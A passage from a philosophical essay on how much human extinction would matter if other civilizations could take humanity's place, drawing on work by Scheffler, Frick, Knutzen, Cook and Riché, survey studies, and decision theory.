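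Now suppose you also learn that an equally good civilization will flourish in our place. The cancer researcher gains nothing from this, since the newcomers will not get human cancers. A mathematician might take some comfort if the newcomers were going to read her proofs, but a poet who writes in Welsh probably would not. How much the replacement helps depends on whether the newcomers continue what people here were doing, much more than on how happy they are.

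Scheffler explains such reactions by a kind of conservatism, on which valuing something partly involves wanting it to last. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude. Someone who cares only about the amount of value in the world is indifferent between gaining a thing worth 5 without losing anything and gaining a thing worth 10 by destroying another worth 5. Cohen thought that sane people are not indifferent, because they care about particular valuable things as well as the total. On his view, replacing humanity with an equally good civilization is a loss, and replacing it with a slightly better one might be too.

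Being the only intelligence adds little to this reason for wanting humanity to survive. Parents do not love their children less because other families have children too. But if nobody else exists, we lose the consolation that someone might find our libraries after we are gone and care about what is in them.

Attachment is a less secure basis for concern about the distant future. People a million years from now may share few of our projects, and if so, we may be no more attached to them than to the newcomers. Scheffler also says he is describing his own attitudes and those of people who share them, so his account offers little to someone who does not mind if humanity ends.

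Toby Handfield also argues that the main reasons to prolong our species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour a quicker end, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons. That conflict could arise sooner if there were a successor that would do better than humanity and lacked only the space we take up.

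### Humanity as something valuable in itself

Scheffler briefly considers the idea that human existence has so much impersonal value that any future with people is better than every future without them, but he finds it implausible. In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) defends the more modest claim that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. He contrasts this with the claim that we should ensure humanity's survival to maximize the number of happy lives.

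Frick's account appeals to people who share what the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. They cannot object to extinction on the grounds that it prevents future happiness, but they can object that it destroys humanity. Similarly, someone can object to the destruction of a great painting without thinking that artists have a duty to paint as many pictures as possible.

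If final value belongs to this particular species with its particular history, no replacement can make up for its loss, just as an equally good painting by someone else would not make up for a museum's loss of a Vermeer. It would then make no difference whether humanity was the only intelligence. But perhaps final value belongs to intelligent life, of which humanity is one example. A zookeeper who cares about tigers only as a species can accept the death of one tiger if others remain, but will be desperate to save the last one. On this view, a replacement would preserve what matters, and humanity's survival is far more important if it is the only example of intelligent life.

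Frick does not settle what would count as humanity's survival. *‘Humanity’*, a later paper on this question, suggests that most people, when pressed, do not equate humanity with the humans now alive. They seem to treat it more like a corporation, which can outlast all its staff. If so, humanity might survive in beings who were not biologically human but had inherited our languages and institutions. These beings would count as humanity's descendants, as would machines that carried on its projects.

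This kind of value also affects the earlier calculations. Suppose that humanity's survival has a value F that no successor could supply. Leaving out humanity's influence on its neighbours, the stake is then

H − pR + F

In the test case, everything except F cancels out. F need not depend on how many galaxies humanity settles, since a million people could keep humanity in existence as well as a trillion could. If H is 100 and F is 1, F makes up about 1% of the stake when humanity is alone. Finnveden's neighbours reduce the rest of the stake to 1.8, so F then makes up more than a third. Irreplaceable value would therefore be a larger part of the case for survival in a crowded universe than in an empty one. Some people who believe in such value would refuse to measure it on the same scale as welfare, but they would still have to decide how much welfare to give up for it.

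### Unfinished work

In *Unfinished Business* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Knutzen argues that extinction would also be bad because it would leave important work undone. Extinction now would stop that work near its beginning. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one type of stone tool to the next, but we took only about 250 years to get from discovering cells to reading the human genome.

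Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal. Art has no obvious end point, so we can ask whether it would be good to continue it but not whether it would be good to complete it. Science does have a goal, a systematic understanding of nature, but its progress-value is limited because the work could in principle be finished. Progress-value also depends on history. If humanity had never started any such project, or had completed them all, extinction would not be bad in this way, though it could still be bad in others.

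Knutzen also thinks this value is separate from welfare. If future scientists found a single theory of all the physical forces and it made nobody better off, the discovery would still seem worth making. Someone who thinks only welfare matters will disagree, and Knutzen does not claim to have an argument that would persuade them.

Knutzen compares science to a relay race run over many generations, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they never see the finish. The test case raises the question of whether the newcomers could count as later runners in our race. Knutzen says it does not matter which individuals continue it, but he has future human beings in mind. It would be natural to say that the newcomers had continued the race if they read our physics and built on it, but if they had worked out all of physics for themselves before they arrived, they would seem more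 like another team that had already won.

Whether another civilization's success would be enough depends on what makes the work valuable. Knutzen says that his view concerns projects already under way, not the number of achievements in the universe, which suggests that only humanity can complete its own projects. But he also says that completing a project has value only if its goal is worth reaching. Perhaps what matters is that somebody understands nature. In that case, being alone would matter a great deal, because if humanity died out, nobody ever would. It would also matter whether anyone lived in a galaxy forever out of reach, which makes no difference on the total view. If they had already finished physics, the universe would contain that understanding whatever happened to us.

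Knutzen thinks unfinished moral work is different. Feeding everyone may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it is not a reason to keep humanity going, because after extinction nobody would be hungry. This seems right for problems that only humans have, but wild animals would continue to suffer without us. If only humans could ever learn to relieve that suffering, this unfinished moral work is also a reason to survive. But newcomers as wise as our descendants could take over the work without having read any of our books.

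### The claims of people who never exist

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only on their own behalf. In 2017, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns used this theory to ask what would be wrong with human extinction. She argues that the loss of rational life is not an admissible reason against extinction, because it burdens no particular person. Neither is the loss of future generations, since people who never exist bear no burdens. The only admissible reasons are harms to people who do exist, such as an early death.

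For Finneron-Burns, then, neither the newcomers nor humanity's uniqueness matters directly, though both could matter through their effects on people alive today. If Scheffler is right about how people would react to the coming end of humanity, their loss of purpose is a burden they could complain about. The prospect of a worthy successor might relieve it a little.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualists can give weight to people who might never exist. They borrow an idea from Parfit's final paper, that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. A person who would have had a good life could then object to a principle that allowed us to prevent that life, because it denied them a benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek reject the more familiar claim that never existing is as bad as having a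 life that is neither good nor bad. If that claim were true, almost anything we did would harm someone, because even small choices affect who will be conceived. The resulting objections would rule out almost every moral principle.

Beard and Kaczmarek's reply has an odd result in the test case. Possible humans could object to humanity's extinction, but many of the newcomers will exist only if humanity dies out, and they could object just as strongly to its survival. If we pair off these objections, they cancel, leaving only the harm to people alive now, who have good reason to want to live. If humanity is alone and nobody would replace it, nothing cancels the objections of possible humans, so extinction is harder to justify on Beard and Kaczmarek's version of contractualism, though not on Finneron-Burns's.

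### Losing one kind of mind among several

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to Tabarrok's argument that neighbours make humanity's survival less important. He compared it to asking why anyone should worry about French, Arabic or Bengali if English, Mandarin and Hindi will survive, or why it matters whether your university closes if others will continue to teach. He allowed that our strong feelings about such things might be an evolved self-deception. But he argued that a variety of languages, civilizations and species makes the whole more resilient, complex and interesting, and that our descendants might have kinds of experience that no other species would.

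The comparison with languages is useful because a language can disappear without anyone dying. The grandchildren of its last speakers may be just as happy speaking Spanish. Many people still regret the loss, which suggests they value something besides welfare. But part of their regret may have other causes, such as the pressure that made the speakers give up the language.

Variety differs from uniqueness in that it is a reason to save humanity mainly if humanity has a few neighbours. Suppose that the welfare in a region of space is worth 100 however many civilizations share it, and that variety adds 10 each time the number of different civilizations doubles. If there are two and one dies out, the other takes its space and only the 10 is lost. If there are a thousand, losing one reduces the value of variety by about 0.014. If there is only one and nothing replaces it, the whole 100 is lost,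 but none of that is a loss of variety, because there was none. Variety also gives no reason to prevent our replacement by a successor that would evolve on Earth only after we were gone, since one kind of civilization would follow another rather than exist alongside it.

Miller also acknowledged that more kinds of civilization could mean a greater chance of catastrophic conflict, and that a single peaceful one might do better. Tabarrok answered that we can compare a family's genes or a university's research with whatever might replace them, but that we don't have the evidence to compare ourselves with aliens.

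### Whether being the only one confers worth

Kahane calls his argument for humanity's possible cosmic significance "embarrassingly simple". We have value, and if we are alone, nothing else in the universe does. In that case, we are the only thing that deserves attention when everything is taken into account. This "we" includes other animals on Earth, so to show that humans are especially significant, he adds that intelligence makes a higher kind of value possible.

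He also considers whether lifeless things might have value. If the Grand Canyon is valuable even when nobody sees it, then the canyons on countless dead planets are valuable too, and their combined value might exceed ours. Kahane finds this absurd. Hardly anyone would think that an asteroid that killed all life on Earth had improved the planet by leaving some magnificent craters.

The argument may show that we would be significant, but it is less clear that significance gives anyone a reason to act. A thing's significance depends partly on what else exists, so it can increase without anything getting better. If humanity accounts for a tenth of all the value in the universe and all other beings die, humanity will account for all the value that remains. We would then be more significant, but that would be no reason to welcome the deaths.

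We might still use significance to decide what to pay attention to. In Kahane's example, a person who has just witnessed a terrible tragedy should not be fretting about a stain on their suit. But the stain seems trivial because the tragedy deserves that same person's attention more. A civilization that we can neither help nor harm does not deserve the attention of people trying to deflect an asteroid more than the asteroid does. Kahane writes that being alone would give our efforts to avert disaster "a cosmic urgency". Our efforts would be urgent because nobody else could make good the loss, but we already account for this in the formula by setting p to zero.

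Kahane accepts that the existence of beings like us matters much more than whether they are human. The test case sets aside his point that we would be hard to replace. If the newcomers are the only intelligent beings left, they become the most significant thing in the universe, as we were.

His claim about rarity and the ancient statue is separate. Suppose that a statue is worth 100 if it is the only one of its kind. If each of two such statues were worth only 40, smashing one would raise the total from 80 to 100, which is hard to accept. To avoid this, the two must be worth at least 100 together. If they are worth 60 each, losing one lowers the total by 20, while losing the only one lowers it by 100. This supports Parfit's "even more", but the claim about rarity is now the same as the earlier idea that value levels off as numbers grow. It also allows for replacement, because a new statue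 of the same kind would restore the 100.

Kahane goes further and says that we become more special the larger and emptier the universe is. If that made our survival more valuable, discovering another billion lifeless galaxies would be a reason to spend more on asteroid defence. This fits badly with his own argument that size does not matter.

### How people judge extinction

Psychologists have tested some of these intuitions. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Those who expected a better future for humanity tended to think extinction would be worse.

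The researchers then adapted Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, said whether the gap between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was larger. Choosing the second gap meant treating extinction as uniquely bad. Other groups answered the same question about zebras, or about a catastrophe that sterilized people instead of killing them. One group read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. Another read that surviving humans would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

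The table shows the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. The three samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
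| Long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases over the original question are statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the immediate deaths and neglect the long term unless something reminds them of it. The large effect of an excellent future suggests that people do respond to the size of H. But participants in that group also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so some may have been reacting to that loss rather than the loss of happiness.

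More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras than when they were humans. This could seem to support Frick, since people may value zebras mainly as a species. Schubert and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that people feel less for individual zebras and so pay less attention to the immediate deaths.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found similar attitudes in the United States and China. In samples of 185 and 251 Americans and 143 Chinese participants, 66% to 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, failing in a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first is close to Knutzen's idea of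 unfinished work, although "progress" could also mean what humanity has already achieved.

Most people did not treat preventing extinction as the top priority. The 251 Americans ranked it sixth out of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers first asked half of them about a threat to a city of one million people, to make the scale of extinction more vivid. This half said a lower probability of extinction would be enough to make preventing it society's top priority, with a median of 9.5% compared with 20% in the other half. But when they compared extinction directly with other issues, both halves gave it about the same priority. If people's priorities change so little with what is at stake, learning that humanity is alone might not change them much either.

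Another study suggests that people want more from the future than a large amount of happiness. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred a longer future with fewer people alive at a time, such as one million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more populous one. This result fits Frick's view that humanity's continued existence is valuable for its own sake, but it would also fit a general preference for long histories, which a successor could satisfy.

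None of the experiments described here varies whether other intelligent beings exist. Researchers could do this by telling some participants that humanity will have a long and excellent future if it survives, and telling others that an equally good civilization will take its place if it does not. If both groups were equally likely to find extinction uniquely bad, that would suggest people care about humanity in particular. If the second group were much less likely to, a successor could probably supply most of what people fear losing. A third group could read that many civilizations exist but that none can ever reach our part of space. Their answers would show whether people agree with Kahane that our survival matters less if other civilizations exist.

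## If we do not know whether anyone else exists

We have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction without knowing whether other civilizations exist, unlike participants in such an experiment, who could be told. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38% to 85%, depending on which observations they include. Other ways of reasoning give a figure close to zero.

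Suppose that the stake is 100 if the reachable universe is otherwise empty and 2 if it is crowded with civilizations about as good as ours, which is close to what Finnveden's simulations imply. With only a 10% chance that it is empty, the expected stake is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 10 + 1.8 = 11.8

About 85% of this value comes from the case where no one else exists. Similarly, nearly all of a smoke alarm's value comes from the rare night when there is a fire.

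The last column shows the effect on priorities by comparing lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point with making the future 1% better if humanity survives. It also assumes that humanity's future is worth 100 in an empty universe and 5 in a crowded one, where others would replace 3 of the 5 if we died out.

| Chance that the reachable universe is empty | Expected stake | Share from the empty case | Value of preventing extinction relative to improving the future |
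|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 11.8 | 85% | 0.81 |
| 2% | 4.0 | 51% | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 5% | 0.41 |

Someone who is 90% sure of neighbours should therefore set these priorities much as if there were none. Only people who are more than 98% sure should plan mainly for a crowded universe. At 90%, the probable neighbours still reduce the expected stake to about an eighth of 100. That reduction matters when comparing long-term projects with work such as treating malaria, which benefits people alive today whether or not anyone lives in other galaxies.

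### What the calculation assumes

This reasoning relies on the total view, on maximizing expected value, and on counting only what one's own act causes. On the average view, being alone can make survival less important, so we might have to swap the 100 and the 2.

People who accept the total view may still hesitate to let an unlikely case decide so much. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate, MacAskill considers a choice between a guaranteed wonderful society in our solar system and a gamble on a larger one. He finds it problematic to choose the gamble even if it offers a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large, with extinction otherwise. He adds that views on which extra size counts for less have serious problems too. Someone who shares his reluctance will give the empty case less weight. If a stake 50 times as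 large counts as only 10 times as important, the two cases contribute 2 and 1.8, so neither dominates.

The assumption about causes looks the most innocent of the three, but dropping it can reverse the conclusion.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Imagine that a machine makes an exact copy of you and puts the two of you in separate, identical rooms. You can keep $10 or give it up, in which case your copy gets $15. Your copy has the same choice, and you get $15 if your copy gives up the $10.

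On causal decision theory, the best option is the one with the best effects. Nothing you do affects your copy's choice, and keeping the money leaves you $10 richer whatever your copy does, so you should keep it. On evidential decision theory, the best option is the one you would be happiest to learn that you had chosen. You and your copy think alike, so if you keep the money, your copy almost certainly does too, and you end up with $10. If you give it up, you almost certainly end up with $15. So you should give it up, even though your choice does not affect your copy's.

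Critics of evidential decision theory object that an action can be good news without producing good results. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for chewing gum and a fatal disease, and that gum itself is harmless. Chewing gum would be bad news about your genes, so the theory seems to recommend avoiding it, which is absurd. Defenders reply that once you have noticed your craving, you already have the bad news, and you learn nothing more by giving in to it. This reply does not affect the case of the two rooms, where your choice is still the best evidence you have about your copy's choice.

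### Counting the copies

A large enough universe would contain exact copies of us, and they are in the same position as the copy in the other room. They live too far away to use our share of space, and each of their civilizations may or may not have neighbours of its own.

There should be more copies if civilizations arise often than if they arise rarely. Suppose there are 100 times as many in the crowded case. On evidential decision theory, your decision to work on preventing extinction is evidence that all of them decide the same, so their stakes count along with yours:

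empty: 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10

crowded: 0.9 × 100 × 2 = 180

The crowded case now makes up 95% of the expected stake, instead of 15%. Any ratio above about six would make it the larger part, and the true ratio could be far higher than 100. Sandberg and colleagues' estimates allow for life so rare that it would begin only once in an enormous number of regions the size of ours, and copies would then be rarer by a similar factor. But the ratio cannot grow without limit, because when expanding civilizations become too common, hardly anyone still sees an empty sky.

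Evidential reasoning raises the total value of preventing extinction from 11.8 to 190, because each decision is correlated with many others. But it raises the value of improving the future even more, so preventing extinction becomes less important by comparison.

### The self-indication assumption

The self-indication assumption leads to the same weights without any change of decision theory. If you accept it, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, so the probability of a theory, given that you exist, is proportional to

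(its probability beforehand) × (the number of observers in your situation if it is true)

In the example, this gives 10 × 1 for the empty case and 90 × 100 for the crowded one, so the chance that the universe is empty falls from 10% to about 0.1%. Someone who then counts only what they cause gets an expected stake of 0.11 from the empty case and 2.0 from the crowded one. The ratio is 1 to 18, the same as with the copies.

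The assumption has the strange consequence that if two physical theories fit every observation equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, we should be almost certain of that one without doing an experiment. People who find this unacceptable can still reach the same practical conclusion through evidential decision theory.

Combining the two would count the copies twice, giving 10 against 18,000. To avoid this, Tristan Cook pairs evidential decision theory with a more modest rule in the 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Under this rule, your existence rules out theories on which nobody has your exact experiences, but does not favour theories on which many people do. You then count the copies only once, when you ask what your choice is evidence for.

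### Cook's simulations

Cook replaces the two cases with a wide range of possible universes. He describes each one with eight quantities, including the number of hard steps, their average difficulty, how long planets can stay habitable, how fast civilizations expand and what fraction of them ever expand. He draws their values at random from ranges that produce about as many civilizations as Sandberg and colleagues' estimates do. His middle version gives roughly even odds that fewer than one civilization arises in a region the size of the observable universe.

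He then takes account of three observations: we belong to an advanced civilization, it appeared about 4.5 billion years into the roughly 5.5 billion that he assumes Earth is habitable, and we see no expanding civilizations. To weight each universe in a decision on the total view, he multiplies its starting probability by the number of our copies whose civilizations go on to expand and by the space each of those civilizations would get.

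The table shows how much weight goes to the possibility that we are alone in the observable universe, for three starting views about how easily civilizations arise. The weights in the first column of results are probabilities, while those in the other two are for making decisions, and someone could act on them while still thinking it quite likely that we are alone.

| Starting view | Self-indication assumption | Copies, total view | Copies, average view |
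|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 70% |
| Middle | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 89% |
| Pessimistic | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 94% |

On the total view, the starting point hardly matters because the number of copies far outweighs it. The number of copies does not have the same effect on the average view. If civilizations are 100 times as common, there are 100 times as many copies, but each affects the average less because it is a much smaller share of everyone who lives. That leaves mostly the evidence from our early date, which favours an empty universe in Cook's analysis.

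Multiplying by the space each civilization gets also changes which universes get the most weight. A universe with a very high weight under the self-indication assumption has about 7,000 expanding civilizations per region the size of the observable universe, but only about 2.5% of civilizations like ours expand. The assumption favours anything that leaves room for more observers like us, including theories on which most of them fail. Katja Grace pointed out in 2010 that it therefore gives a reason for pessimism about our own future. A universe with a high weight when space counts too has only about 150 expanding civilizations per region, but about 90% of civilizations expand. Universes where everybody fails get little weight on this measure because choices matter little in them. In the universe with 150 expanding civilizations per region, humanity would get roughly half the space it could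 have had alone.

These results also depend on what happens when civilizations meet. Cook shows that if they are likely enough to fight, and fighting destroys resources, someone who holds the total view should act as if there were no neighbours. If trade were profitable enough, however, even someone who holds the average view should act as if neighbours existed.

The method leaves out copies whose civilizations never expand, and copies inside short-lived computer simulations of civilizations like ours. Cook assumes that their choices matter much less because they affect so little space. This assumption would be wrong if the effects of our actions now faded long before anyone left the solar system. In that case, helping people alive today would look better by comparison, whichever kind of universe we were in.

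### Riché's estimate

If humanity never spread, others might take some of the space it would have used. Maxime Riché used the work of Finnveden and Cook to estimate how much. The estimate depends on whose choices one counts along with one's own.

| What counts | Finnveden's figures | Cook's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Only what one's own act causes | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| Exact copies too, weighted by the space they would get | 64% | 84% |
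| Exact copies too, weighted only by their number | slightly over 64% | 90% |

Riché treats 84% as the best guess and 64% as a conservative one. Weighting by space gives lower figures because a copy in an emptier universe has more space at stake and others would use less of it. Without the copies, the hypothesis that others would use most of our share largely fails, for the same reason the empty case dominated the initial calculation.

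Riché also considers links beyond those between exact copies. Our choices might be evidence about civilizations that resemble ours but appeared at another time, or about everyone who shapes a civilization that later spreads. Counting these links would probably raise the 84% figure, since they give even more weight to universes with many civilizations.

The loss from extinction also depends on how well others would use the space. Riché treats humanity as typical, for the reasons given in *The Convergent Path to the Stars*. The best guess is that others would create between 95% and 99% as much value as we would from the same resources, and Riché uses 90% to be cautious. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.9 gives about 0.76, which Riché rounds to 75%. Only a quarter of the value of humanity's future would then depend on its survival.

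Riché uses a simple model to illustrate the effect on priorities. In one version, if humanity spreads through space, its future has a two in three chance of being good, which is assigned a value of 1, and a one in three chance of being worthless. The table shows the value of moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another.

| Change | If nobody would replace us | If others would make up 75% |
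|---|---|---|
| From no future to one with the usual odds | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| From a worthless future to a good one | 1 | 1 |
| From a worthless future to none | 0 | 0.5 |

The value of preventing extinction falls from two thirds of the value of improving the future to one sixth. The last row is positive when there are neighbours because a worthless civilization would occupy space that they could have used well. Riché concludes that people who care about the long term should favour making the future good if humanity survives over making sure that it survives. This would mean less emphasis on preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and more on the values of the AI systems that Riché expects to shape any civilization that spreads. The reasons for protecting people alive today would remain.

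### How solid the 75% is

The 84% comes from measuring the area under a curve in one of Cook's published charts. Riché read the same chart by eye and got 82%, so measurement error is not a serious problem. The estimate depends much more on the assumptions behind the curve.

Riché notes that the 84% figure omits two factors, one that would lower it and one that would raise it. Other civilizations might take up to 40 billion years to reach our share of space, and many stars would burn out in the meantime. Roughly correcting for this lowers the 84% to 79%. But another species might evolve on Earth and use the space that aliens would leave empty. A 46% chance of this, as in the earlier example that weighted optimism and pessimism about evolution equally, would raise the 84% to about 91%.

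The 90% figure is much less certain. Riché's own 80% range for how well others would do, compared with us, runs from a quarter as well to twice as well. At the low end, others would make up for only 21% of the value of our future, and preventing extinction would keep most of its importance. At the high end, they would make up for 168%, and our survival would make the long-term future worse. A single best guess in the middle of this range is reasonable for calculating an expected value, but new arguments could easily change it.

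In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden reaches a milder conclusion by a slightly different route, "evidential cooperation in large worlds", which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017. Suppose that distant agents with other values reason much as you do. If you give up a little of what you value to promote their values, this is evidence that they will do something for yours. People who accept this have some reason to care whether aliens get what they want, even without sharing the aliens' goals.

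In a draft of *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden calls the effect on extinction risks other than AI "minor" and thinks it is unlikely to more than halve their importance. About a third of our share would stay empty without us. Finnveden would also be surprised if the argument gave us reason to care about a random alien's values more than half as much as we care about our own. The next table shows how much of the value of preventing extinction remains under different combinations of these assumptions.

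| Share of our space that others would use | Their use counts half as much as ours | Their use counts 90% as much |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 68% remains | 42% remains |
| 84% | 58% remains | 24% remains |

Finnveden and Riché differ mostly on how much to value what aliens would do, rather than on how many aliens there are.

*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that an agent's decisions are plausibly much more closely linked to those of agents who share its values than to those of agents who do not. This would weaken Finnveden's reason to care about what aliens want, and Riché's suggestion that our choices are linked to those of everyone who shapes a civilization. It does not affect the argument from exact copies, since exact copies share our values by definition.

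That argument works only if the universe is large enough to contain exact copies, most simply by being infinite. But an infinite universe can contain infinitely many copies whether civilizations are common or rare, and its total welfare may be infinite too. Cook deals with this by counting copies per region of a fixed size. He also concedes that some ways of making ethics work in an infinite universe look more like the average view, which in his results favours acting as if we were alone.

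### If we are unsure how to decide

People who cannot choose between the two decision theories might give some weight to both. Riché suggests that the evidential theory would then dominate, even if it had only a small chance of being right. On the causal theory, one person's choice affects one civilization, while the evidential theory also counts the correlated choices of a vast number of that person's copies.

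This conclusion depends on measuring both theories' values on a single scale. Suppose instead that each theory gets influence in proportion to its plausibility, regardless of how much is at stake under it. In the example, the empty case gets 85% of the weight under the causal theory and 5% under the evidential theory. Someone who is 90% confident in the causal theory would then give the empty case 77% of the weight, and someone who finds the two theories equally plausible would give it 45%. Adding up the stakes directly resembles the expected-value reasoning that first made an unlikely empty universe dominate, so people who were uneasy about that step have reason to be uneasy about this one too.

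An astrobiologist objected to Riché that nobody knows enough about the origin of life, consciousness or space travel to move millions of dollars in donations on the basis of such estimates. Riché replied that greater uncertainty strengthens the conclusion, because a wider range of possibilities includes more crowded universes, and those contain most of our copies. This is true only for someone who already counts the copies, because for someone who counts only what they cause, a wider range gives more weight to empty universes, where losing a single civilization would matter most. Another reader concluded, more troublingly, that if our beliefs about aliens are too vague for a precise estimate, we may not be able to say whether any attempt to reduce extinction risks does more good than harm.

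### What neighbours should change in practice

In Tremlett's debate, MacAskill said that the possibility of other civilizations had for some time been one reason he favoured improving the future over preventing the end of all intelligent life from Earth. He was also the reader who suggested to Riché that the effect would be a factor of ten at most. He objected to treating humanity as typical. If our future is worth V by default, and people today could raise or lower that value, he thought it arbitrary to assume that an alien future would be worth V rather than the higher or lower value. He would rather ask whether humanity's prospects are better or worse than those of a randomly chosen civilization.

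Riché answered that this is not a serious problem as long as our efforts would change the value of the future by less than about 1%. This answer fits awkwardly with the recommendation to concentrate on improving the future. If a quarter of the value of our future depends on our survival, lowering the risk of extinction by four percentage points is worth as much as making the future 1% better. If no one could improve the future by more than 1%, reducing the risk of extinction would be the better project whenever we could lower it by more than four points. The recommendation is strongest if people can change the future a great deal, but then the assumption that humanity is typical needs more defence.

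Other disagreements in the debate could have much larger effects than a factor of four. Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, expects humanity's descendants to achieve only about a millionth of the value that the universe's resources would allow. On that view, a one percentage point increase in the chance of using even 1% of those resources as well as possible is worth about 100 times as much as avoiding extinction, whether or not we have neighbours. On the other side, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction lasts forever, while better values and institutions may disappear within a few centuries unless something makes them permanent. MacAskill thinks something probably will, and considers it quite a bit more likely that values or institutions become permanently fixed this century than that humanity goes extinct. Mogensen was inclined to think extinction at least as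 likely.

Neighbours are therefore a reason to shift some effort away from work on extinction, but not to abandon it. They matter most to people who were already undecided between the two kinds of project.

### What finding life would change

The evidence needed to change someone's mind depends on how they decide. In the example, someone who counts only what they cause gives the empty case 10 and the crowded case 1.8. A discovery would have to be about six times as likely in a crowded universe as in an empty one to make the crowded case more important. Someone who counts copies gives the empty case 10 and the crowded case 180, so the evidence would have to favour an empty universe by 18 to 1 to make the empty case more important. On Cook's figures for the total view, the evidence would have to favour an empty universe by about 500 to 1.

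A confirmed second origin of life could easily pass the first of these thresholds, because it would be strong evidence that life starts easily. It would not show that life often goes on to settle galaxies. If life were common and the sky still looked empty, something other than the difficulty of starting life would have to stop it from spreading. Finding microbes would therefore make neighbours more likely, but it would also give us reason to worry that no life spreads far.

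A signal from another civilization would be more informative, since it would show that intelligence is not the obstacle. Cook estimates that, on the self-indication assumption and given that we see no expanding civilizations, there is about an even chance that at least one other civilization has arisen close enough, and long enough ago, for its light to have reached us, though it may have since died out or be too quiet to notice. Seeing an expanding civilization would settle the question, but he thinks there is almost no chance that we will see one in the next thousand years. Listening could also be risky, and Cook cites Matthew Barnett's admittedly fragile estimate of a 0.1% to 0.2% chance that the search for alien signals directly causes human extinction within a thousand years.

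Astronomers might learn more, and sooner, by finding out whether planets around small, long-lived red stars can support advanced life. Cook thinks this would be very valuable to people who hold the average view, or who reason as if they were picked at random from civilizations that actually exist. For them, habitable planets around red stars would greatly raise the chance of neighbours. People who hold the total view and count copies should expect neighbours either way, but they might still have to change their estimate of how many there are. Riché gives the discovery that these planets can support advanced life as an example of one that could make preventing extinction less than a tenth as important.

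The value of a search depends on whether its result would change what anyone does. Suppose the choice is between lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point and making the future 0.8% better. With the figures from the start of this section, lowering the risk is worth 1 in an empty universe and 0.02 in a crowded one, while improving the future is worth 0.8 and 0.04. Someone who counts only what they cause, and gives the empty case a 10% chance, should narrowly prefer to prevent extinction. Knowing for certain which universe we live in would raise the expected value of their choice by about 15%, because they would switch if it were crowded. Someone who counts 100 times as many copies in the crowded case should already prefer to improve the future, and certainty would add only about 0.5%. A search with real telescopes would add less than these figures because it would provide much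 less than certainty.

Finding no life after centuries of searching and thousands of planets would be strong evidence that we are alone in the Galaxy, but only weak evidence that nobody would ever use what we left behind if we went extinct. In Cook's results for the total view, about 40 expanding civilizations arise in a region the size of the one we could affect. If that region contains about 20 billion galaxies, there is one such civilization for every 500 million galaxies. Our galaxy could be lifeless apart from the Earth, and so could every galaxy near it, without making such a universe any less likely to contain others who would use what we left.
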